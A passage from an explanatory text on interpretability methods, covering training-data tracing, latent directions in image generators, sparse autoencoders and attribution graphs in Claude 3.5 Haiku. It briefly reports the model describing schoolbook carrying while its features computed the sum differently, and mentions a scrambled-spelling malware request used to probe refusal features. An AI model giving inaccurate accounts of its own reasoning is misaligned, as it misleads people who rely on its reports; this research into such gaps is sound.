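Searching for similar text takes much less computation than estimating influence, and is sometimes better at finding the document that states a fact. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It did well on the invented facts because their made-up names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

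*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for tracing outputs back to trillions of training tokens. The tool looks for the longest passages of an output that appear word for word in the training data, using an index for fast exact matching, then ranks the matching documents with BM25. It needs access to the training data, which many companies do not publish.

An exact match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without the matching document. "Once upon a time" occurs in so many stories that deleting any one of them would make no difference. But if a model reproduces a whole page that occurs only in the novelist's book, copying is by far the most likely explanation, even without an influence estimate.

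A document can also influence an output without matching it. A paraphrase may teach the model a fact but share no long phrase with the answer. Small edits can also hide direct copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another search method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. OLMoTrace did better for passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable.

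Citations in a chatbot's answer usually refer to documents that the software found by searching and added to the prompt, not to training data. The methods for scoring parts of a prompt therefore apply to these documents, and they don't require retraining the model. Like a self-explanation, the citation itself is often text that the model wrote, and it may point to a page that supports a sentence the model would have written anyway. A reader can use such a citation to check whether the sentence is true, but not to find out why the model wrote it.

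## Finding meaningful directions in the latent space of image generators

Some image generators take no prompt. For example, a generative adversarial network trained on portraits turns a random latent code, often 512 numbers, into a face. In the simplest designs, only the code differs between faces, so the code and what the network does with it must explain why a face has glasses. But no single number in the code stands for glasses. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a combined change to all the numbers that adds glasses to almost any face.

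The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample many latent codes and generate a picture from each.
2. Find a direction, using either labels for the pictures or the way the vectors vary.
3. Move some codes along the direction and generate their pictures again.
4. Measure whether the intended attribute changed, and whether anything else did.

### Directions from labels and directions from variance

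Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used labels. They generated 500,000 faces with a network called PGGAN, and a classifier scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of their codes. This gives a flat boundary between, say, codes for faces with glasses and codes for faces without. The direction is the vector n of length 1 that points straight across the boundary, and the edit is

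z_edit = z + αn

where z is the original code and α sets the strength. The method's name is InterFaceGAN.

Each boundary correctly classified at least 95.6% of the test faces, which were the 30% of extreme faces held back from training. On the other 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose, so a flat boundary is only an approximation. The 80.1% accuracy for glasses is hard to interpret because faces with glasses were rare and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always answering "no glasses".

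Edits also have a limited range. A random code almost never lies more than 5 units from a boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved codes farther than that, the faces no longer looked like the same people.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found directions without labels. It mainly studied StyleGAN, which first converts the random code z into a second vector, w, and then feeds w into every layer. The researchers sampled many w vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A person then names each direction after looking at pictures edited along it.

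When the researchers fixed a cat picture's components along the eight directions with the most variation and randomised the other 504, the cat kept its pose while its appearance and background varied. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

Still, a high-variance direction may change several attributes at once. For example, the second component for faces mixed head rotation with gender. Researchers call such attributes entangled. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, report that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

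Some side effects probably come from the training pictures. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, as in many advertisements. A direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face, so even a well-chosen name for a direction may describe its effect on only some pictures.

### Removing a side effect

Suppose the unit directions for age, a, and glasses, g, have a cosine of 0.6. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A code's age score is its position along a, and its glasses score is its position along g. Moving one unit along g raises the glasses score by 1 and the age score by 0.6, so the face gets glasses and looks older. To prevent this, one subtracts the shared component:

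g′ = g − 0.6a

Moving along g′ changes the age score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the glasses score by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The new direction has length 0.8. Rescaled to length 1, it raises the glasses score by 0.8 per unit, so it takes 1.25 units to match the increase from one unit along g.

The correction keeps the linear age score constant, but the face may still look older because the score only approximates apparent age. Other attributes can still change, so keeping gender fixed would require a separate subtraction. If the classifier that labelled the pictures tends to rate people with glasses as older, the age direction partly encodes glasses, and the subtraction removes some of the intended effect.

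The overlap can reflect a real correlation in the generated images. When codes come from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between their scores. In PGGAN, age and glasses had a cosine of 0.38, and the classifier's scores for them had a correlation of 0.35. Older faces had glasses more often, as they did in the training photographs. The uncorrected direction therefore shows what tends to accompany glasses in this model's faces. The corrected direction is better for showing how a particular face would look with glasses at the same age.

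*InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer study of the method, checks for side effects by scoring the edited faces with the attribute classifier. Moving PGGAN's codes towards old age raised the age score by 0.50, the male score by 0.35 and the glasses score by only 0.08, but adding glasses raised the age score considerably. The cosine between the age and glasses directions cannot show this difference, since it is the same in either order.

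In StyleGAN's second latent space, W, the directions for age and glasses were almost perpendicular, but moving towards old age still raised the glasses score by 0.20. Subtracting the component the two directions share doesn't help because there is almost none. Shen and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier and described the age direction in this space as already including glasses.

A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that an edit has no side effects. Testing for side effects requires generating the edited pictures and scoring them, which works only for attributes that have a classifier. If the age direction also changed people's earrings, these five scores would not show it. *InterFaceGAN* adds a broader check with a face recognition program. In PGGAN, changing gender altered a person's identity most and changing the smile altered it least.

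Applying an edit to only some layers can also reduce side effects. In GANSpace, one component changed both head rotation and gender, but applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation. In InterFaceGAN, the first two of StyleGAN's 18 layers accounted for most of the change in pose but little of the change in smile.

### Switching units off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) intervened on units inside the network instead of changing the latent code. A unit here is one channel of a layer, which produces a small map of activity across the picture. Researchers had already switched off units in classifiers, and this paper applied the technique to image generators to test whether a unit that seems to represent trees actually produces them.

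In the first stage, a segmentation program marks the objects in many generated pictures, and the researchers measure how well each unit's active region overlaps with each kind of object. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many shapes and colours. Its overlap score was 0.34, which is the area the unit and the tables share divided by the total area they cover together.

The second stage tests for cause. The researchers force a set of units to zero, or to a high value typical of the object, and leave the other units in that layer alone. They define the average causal effect as

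(average amount of the object with the units on) − (average amount with the units off)

Because neither term is the original picture, a large effect could come mainly from switching the units on. In that case, switching them off might remove little, so it helps to examine removal separately.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs made these objects smaller but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network has learned no alternative to drawing chairs because chairs define a conference room. Other units may also have contributed to the chairs, which would produce the same result.

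Context also affects what a unit does. Switching on 20 "door" units in pictures of churches added doors to buildings, in a style and size that suited each building, but not to the sky or trees. The label "door unit" is therefore a useful description of what the unit can do in some places, but later layers can cancel its effect elsewhere.

The paper also reports the effect of switching off 20 units that people had identified as apparent causes of visual defects. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17, which suggests that the improvement was not a general effect of removing units.

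### Comparing hundreds of directions

Checking directions one at a time becomes impractical when a method finds hundreds. Applying 500 directions to 500 codes produces 250,000 edited pictures. *Concept Lens* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that groups directions with similar effects and codes with similar pictures, so a user can start with a few examples from each group.

The tool measures how far each edit moves a picture in a space of image features. A high average distance means a group of edits has a large effect, and a low standard deviation means the size of the effect is consistent. Colours show both values and update when the user selects some of the pictures.

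In one example, a direction closed the eyes of most cats but had little effect on a group of kittens. Jeong and colleagues found that kittens in the training pictures usually had their eyes open. The direction also opened the mouths of some other cats. Someone who had looked at only a few adult cats could easily have named the direction "closed eyes" and missed both problems.

However, the measure of consistency compares only the sizes of the edits. If a direction closed one cat's eyes and turned another cat's head, the two edits could be the same size and count as consistent. Jeong and colleagues call the measure a proxy, so users still need to look at the pictures.

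### Why variational autoencoders do not separate factors by themselves

Finding meaningful directions would be easier if each number in the code controlled one attribute from the start. Training a variational autoencoder pulls its codes towards a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, which seemed a promising way to achieve this. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone doesn't guarantee that each coordinate controls one attribute.

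Suppose a decoder draws faces from two independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The first, z₁, controls age and the second, z₂, controls the width of the smile. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. A second decoder can reverse the rotation and then generate the same face as the first. The two decoders produce the same faces with the same probabilities, but in the second, changing u₁ alone changes both age and smile. The training data contain only faces, so no amount of such data can determine which decoder has the right coordinates.

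The proof extends this to any distribution with independent coordinates by converting each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and they mix every coordinate with every other.

Michal Rolínek and colleagues showed in 2019 that autoencoder training does favour certain rotations in practice, because encoders usually add noise to each coordinate separately. But the favoured axes resemble those of principal component analysis, and they need not correspond to age and smile. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to tell which models had separated the attributes well without using labels.

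Additional information can settle which coordinates are right:

- **Labels.** Even a small set of pictures with known ages can show which coordinate follows age.
- **Pairs.** Two pictures that share some factors and differ in others, such as photographs of one person on the same day with different smiles, show which factors can change separately.
- **Groups.** Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that an observed variable, such as the source of each picture, can identify the factors if their distributions differ enough between its values.
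- **A linear decoder.** If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover them.

The rotated faces show how groups help. Suppose that age and smile both have variance 1 in one collection of photographs, while in another, age has variance 4 and smile still has variance 1. In the second collection, the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A model that requires independent coordinates within each collection can therefore reject this rotation. (The full theorem needs more variation between groups than this, as well as some conditions on the decoder.)

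Except for labels and pairs, these remedies also rely on the factors being independent, at least within groups. Age and glasses were not independent in PGGAN's faces, so a method that required independent coordinates would have to mix them in some way, even if people think of them as separate.

### Sixteen people and an interactive map

Labelled directions and tidy coordinates are useful as explanations only if they help someone understand a model. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested an interactive map of a variational autoencoder's latent space with 16 researchers with computer science backgrounds. The map was meant to help users understand a separate image classifier. Users could pick any point to see the picture the autoencoder decoded from it and the label the classifier gave that picture. They could also use a slider to turn one picture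 gradually into another.

The alternative was a static map that showed only existing pictures, arranged with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together. Each participant used both versions, one with handwritten digits and the other with pictures of clothes.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Draw the boundary between two classes and explain it | No significant difference |
| Work out which changes would turn one class into another | 63% with the static map, 90% with the interactive one |
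| Rank pairs of classes by similarity | No significant difference |
| Rank three regions of the map by how far to trust the classifier there | Nine participants ranked a region without real pictures higher on the interactive map |

The improvement on the second task makes sense, since the slider shows the changes directly, and ten participants named this kind of morphing as the most useful difference. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 52 percentage points. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the three scored tasks. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that the study had too few participants to detect an effect of this size reliably, and significant effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates.

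Besides the slider, the two maps also differed in how they arranged pictures, since the static map used the classifier's outputs and the interactive one used the autoencoder's codes. To test whether the slider caused the improvement, one could give everybody the interactive map and disable the slider for half of them.

More worryingly, when the nine participants saw the classifier give clear labels to generated pictures in an empty part of the map, they trusted it more there than in a region of real pictures, and more than they had before. The empty region had no real examples against which to check those labels. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated pictures clearly and showing how far they are from real ones. The study leaves open whether people without technical training would benefit, and whether such a map would help anyone understand a large image generator.

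### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh looked for directions inside a diffusion model's denoising network rather than in its starting noise, where the same change can affect different pictures in unrelated ways. The network compresses the noisy picture into a small grid of vectors and then expands it again. The activations at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, form what they call h-space.

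Simply changing these activations has little effect, for a reason that the sampling rule makes clear. In the deterministic version of the process, the next picture is

x_t₋₁ = √α_t₋₁ × (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂)/√α_t + √(1 − α_t₋₁) ε̂

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and α_t is the proportion of the original picture's variance that remains at step t. The first term uses the prediction to estimate the finished picture. The second puts back some noise for the next step. Suppose α rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step. A change in ε̂ then affects the first term with a factor of −0.72 and the second with a factor of 0.69, so the two nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the edit only to the first term.

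With this adjustment, the same change in h-space had similar effects on different pictures. A larger change gave a stronger effect, and adding two changes combined their effects. The researchers intervened only in the earlier part of denoising, when the main attributes take shape. René Haas and colleagues later found directions in h-space with principal component analysis and with the help of labels, so both strategies used for GANs also work in diffusion models.

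### Sparse autoencoders and the timing of an edit

Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues (2024) looked for a much larger set of directions in SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can produce a picture in a single step. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from thousands learned without labels. They trained one autoencoder for each of several blocks of the network and found that one block mainly affected composition, another added local details, and another controlled colour, lighting and style. Switching features on or off changed the pictures, which is better evidence of what the features mean than a set of similar-looking examples. In a 2025 revision, the team reported that features learned from one-step generation also worked in four-step generation with SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL model, which needs many more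 steps.

When generation takes many steps, the effect of an intervention depends on when it happens. Berk Tinaz, Zalan Fabian and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this with sparse autoencoders in Stable Diffusion:

| Stage of denoising | What an intervention can change |
|---|---|
| Early | The composition, such as where objects appear |
| Middle | The style, but no longer the composition |
| Late | Small details of texture |

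Researchers could predict the rough layout of the final picture from the features active during the first step, before a person could recognise anything in the noise. A feature may therefore have determined the layout early on even if switching it off late in the process changes nothing.

Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja (2025) used the same kind of feature to remove unwanted styles and objects from a model's output. Their method, SAeUron, trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from many denoising steps, finds the features that respond to a concept, and suppresses them during generation. Removing a concept this way shows that the features affect it in general, but not how much they contributed to any particular picture.

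For the picture of the old sailor in a storm, one would regenerate the image from the same prompt and noise with the "storm" feature switched off from the first step, and see whether the storm disappears. Switching off an unrelated but equally active feature would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the network. If the storm remains, the feature may have been irrelevant, or the prompt may have produced the storm through other features with the same effect.

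## Finding features and pathways inside language models

Sparse autoencoders came to image generators from research on language models. They are used there because a network is hard to explain neuron by neuron when a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts, and the directions it finds are called features.

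A researcher can use the active features to guess what information an activation holds. Explaining an output also requires knowing which features led to others and which led to the word the model wrote.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, computes a strength fᵢ for each of many thousands of features, and rebuilds the activation from those with a strength above zero:

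fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts the directions and the other parameters to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every activation, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to match a single concept.

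The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. For example, if a feature's true strength is 10 and λ is 2, the loss (10 − f)² + 2f is lowest at f = 9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength.

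A second side effect, called feature absorption, matters more for explanation. Suppose the activation at the word "drowned" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for sadness and one for drowning, each with strength 1. Two separate features can rebuild it exactly at a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature pointing in the combined direction can do so with strength √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a drowning feature that includes sadness, and a sadness feature that does not activate when someone drowns. Someone looking for the sadness feature in the sailor's story would not find it, although the information is there.

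Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the loss does not require features to be readable. The sparsest description of an activation might recover the model's concepts, but this assumes that the model builds each activation from a few concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from known features and tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover those features. Three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but good reconstruction alone does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

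### Naming the features

Features have no labels after training, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label describing what they have in common. To check the label, a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

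In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) initially mislabelled a feature. From passages of ordinary text, they took it to mean that a sum ends in 5. They then plotted such features over all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and saw that this one responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The first label would wrongly predict activity for 7 + 8. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" this thoroughly, because nobody can list every case.

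Features can also be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. To handle this, they group related features by hand, which takes judgement and a lot of time.

### From features to a graph

A language model's layers contain two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, which predicts the output of an MLP from its input by way of sparse features. In their version, a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again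 has two terms:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y is an MLP's real output, ŷ the prediction, aᵢ the strength of feature i and Dᵢ all its output directions together. The constant c sets how quickly the penalty rises. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one, so the penalty does less to shrink strong features.

The procedure for explaining one token is as follows:

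1. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model with readable parts.
2. For the prompt in question, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as unexplained "error nodes", and copy the attention patterns from the original model. On this prompt, the replacement's output now matches the original's exactly.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The contribution is the feature's strength times the weight of the connection.
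4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output, counting influence along every path.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The result is an attribution graph over features. Step 4 adds up paths in the same way as for the graphs of generated sentences. With the standard settings, this step removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

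The contributions in step 3 add up, but they don't show what would happen if one of them were missing. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from Texas features, 1.5 from capital features and 0.5 directly from Dallas, and becomes active only when the total exceeds 3. The Texas features contribute half of the total of 4, but removing them lowers the total to 2 and makes the "say Austin" feature completely inactive. Removing the capital features would also make it inactive. This is one reason the graph needs step 6.

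The corrections in step 2 also make the replacement look more accurate than it is. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only cases where the original predicted the token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

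### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

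The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. It named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and gave an answer that was not a capital when they suppressed a group of features that promotes saying a capital. In the best-known test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

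Getting the specific city predicted from the graph is much stronger evidence than getting just any different answer. Disturbing the network at random could easily stop the model from answering "Austin", but would hardly ever produce the predicted city. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the new answer came from the changed internal state.

Still, the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas features. Even if the direct association had supplied 40% of the support for "Austin", a strong enough California signal could have overridden it. The researchers often had to use unnaturally strong changes, and even stronger ones when the replacement was not a US state. The California features also came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so they might carry some information about that city. One could test this by activating the same features while the model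 answers a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent California, the answer should be Los Angeles.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues studied when Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for a rhyme as it writes a line of verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" at each position in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word, so the other positions serve as a control.

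The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Sampling many second lines could show that most end in "rabbit", but not that the model had selected the word before starting the line.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how often the insertion works, not how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

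A graph can also contradict a model's explanation of how it got an answer. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. That explanation is common in its training data and probably comes from there.

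The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict a year. The journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, which add up to 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the feature had the same role in a text without an addition sign. But the labels aren't exact. In the original sum, suppressing the 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, while suppressing the 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

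### What the graphs leave out

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are a selection from that quarter.

| Prompt | What the graph shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that mentions Aunt Sally, then a second one that stops after "Aunt" | The model wrote "Sally" because the name occurred earlier | Why attention went to that name |
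| A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended | The model chose B because of a feature active on option B | How the model recognised 1945 as the right answer |
| A request for malicious software in scrambled spelling | Features for refusal were active just before the reply | What activated them, because almost all the earlier nodes are error nodes |

The first two gaps arise because the method copies the attention patterns instead of explaining them. This matters for long prompts. If the bank's prompt includes ten pages of lending rules and the model applies the right one, the graph would not show how attention selected that rule, which may be the interesting part.

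The graph also shows only active features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer about somebody, one has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers looked for such inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

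Each graph explains one token, given the text so far. It can explain "refused" in the loan letter, but it treats the reasoning before that word as part of the input. Tracing the decision back to the prompt may require a separate graph for an earlier token, and someone has to choose that token.

Given these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues write that their method could easily miss a problem in a model, so finding none would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

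### Where simpler methods did better

If features capture a model's concepts, they should help people detect and control those concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of several layers from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features. Another language model wrote texts that contained each concept.

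Difference-in-means, a competing method, takes only a few lines of code. It averages the model's activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Researchers can then detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation points in the direction of the resulting vector, or steer the model by adding a multiple of that vector to its activations.

A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

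Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection and also beat sparse autoencoders at steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. The supervised methods had the advantage of 144 labelled examples for each concept, which features learned without labels did not have, but this is a small number and models can write such examples cheaply.

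Poor steering results could come from bad labels rather than bad features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. When features were selected and labelled with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. So the features can steer better than the first results suggested. But the method's main attraction is that it needs no labelled data, and the supervised procedure gives up part of that advantage. Prompting had also beaten fine-tuning in the original comparison.

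A method can also steer a model well without explaining its output. For example, a prompt that makes a model mention bridges does not show what caused an earlier mention. Detection is closer to explanation, but sparse autoencoders have done no better at it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

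Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was not a fair test. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce a classifier that works better on new kinds of prompts, since a probe already has the labels it needs for the task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failures and that a good decomposition should at least have come close to the probes. The reply is a persuasive reason to spend research money elsewhere. But the test is weaker evidence about how well features explain the model, because a feature can match the concept the model uses without matching the one in the dataset's labels.

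Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar across a wider range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which the autoencoders had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reports that such advantages repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

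Marks and another participant in the DeepMind discussion agreed on a more modest view, in which sparse autoencoders resemble clustering, which sorts data into groups that are not known beforehand. On this view, the autoencoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses. An engineer who already suspects that a model recognises harmful intent is better off training a probe, but one who has no idea why a model gave a strange answer has more reason to look at the active features.

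Researchers outside the large companies can now check attribution graphs themselves on models they can run, but it is less clear that the graphs have become more accurate. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library that builds and displays these graphs for open models and lets users intervene on the features. The library needs a transcoder trained for the model being studied. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end GPU, so ready-made transcoders matter a great deal. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin), for example, studies two small Gemma 3 models using published transcoders with 16,384 features per layer.

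### Whether the graph describes the model or its replacement

Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph is first of all an explanation of the replacement model. It holds for the original only if the two models work the same way. Matching outputs can't establish this, since the small networks gave the same outputs despite having learned different ways to add. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species.

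Cross-layer transcoders sometimes simplify a process that may occur in the original model. With transcoders trained separately for each layer, the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" produced a graph in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so this interaction disappeared from the graph. The shorter graph is easier to read but probably less faithful to the model.

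The reply to the objection is that the decisive test takes place in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, not the replacement, answered "Sacramento", and a false graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that it only reduces the problem, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

The reply is stronger for some effects than for others. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Researchers define B by how it is computed from the activations, and A by what it adds to them. If they hold attention fixed and remove A, the fall in B follows almost arithmetically from these definitions, and would occur even if the original model made no use of B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted.

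Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Some of that agreement is automatic, for the reason just given. The researchers also disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graph is therefore least reliable for long chains of features, which are often the most interesting part.

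The case studies test these chains only coarsely. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A stricter test would choose the layer and the strength of the change using some prompts, then apply the same settings to others.

For the loan letter, the bank could suppress the features labelled "short employment" in its own model, sample 100 letters and count the refusals. It should then repeat the test with an unrelated group of equally active features. If refusals fall from 70 to 40 when the employment features are suppressed but stay near 70 when the unrelated ones are, the employment features affect the decision, even if the transcoder is inaccurate elsewhere. To support the claim that short employment leads to refusal through "unstable income", the bank would also need to show that changing only the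 income features reduces refusals by about as much.

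## Turning internal states into sentences

Features need labels, and an attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, so someone has to interpret a lot before either explains a loan refusal. An alternative is to train a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe an activation in words. Unlike the bank's model when asked to explain its own letter, the verbalizer receives neither the letter nor the prompt, only vectors recorded while the bank's model was running.

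### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer questions. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. To use one on the loan letter, the bank would:

1. Run its own model on the applicant's prompt and record the activations at one layer, for example at the words about employment.
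2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Does the writer think this applicant is a risk?"
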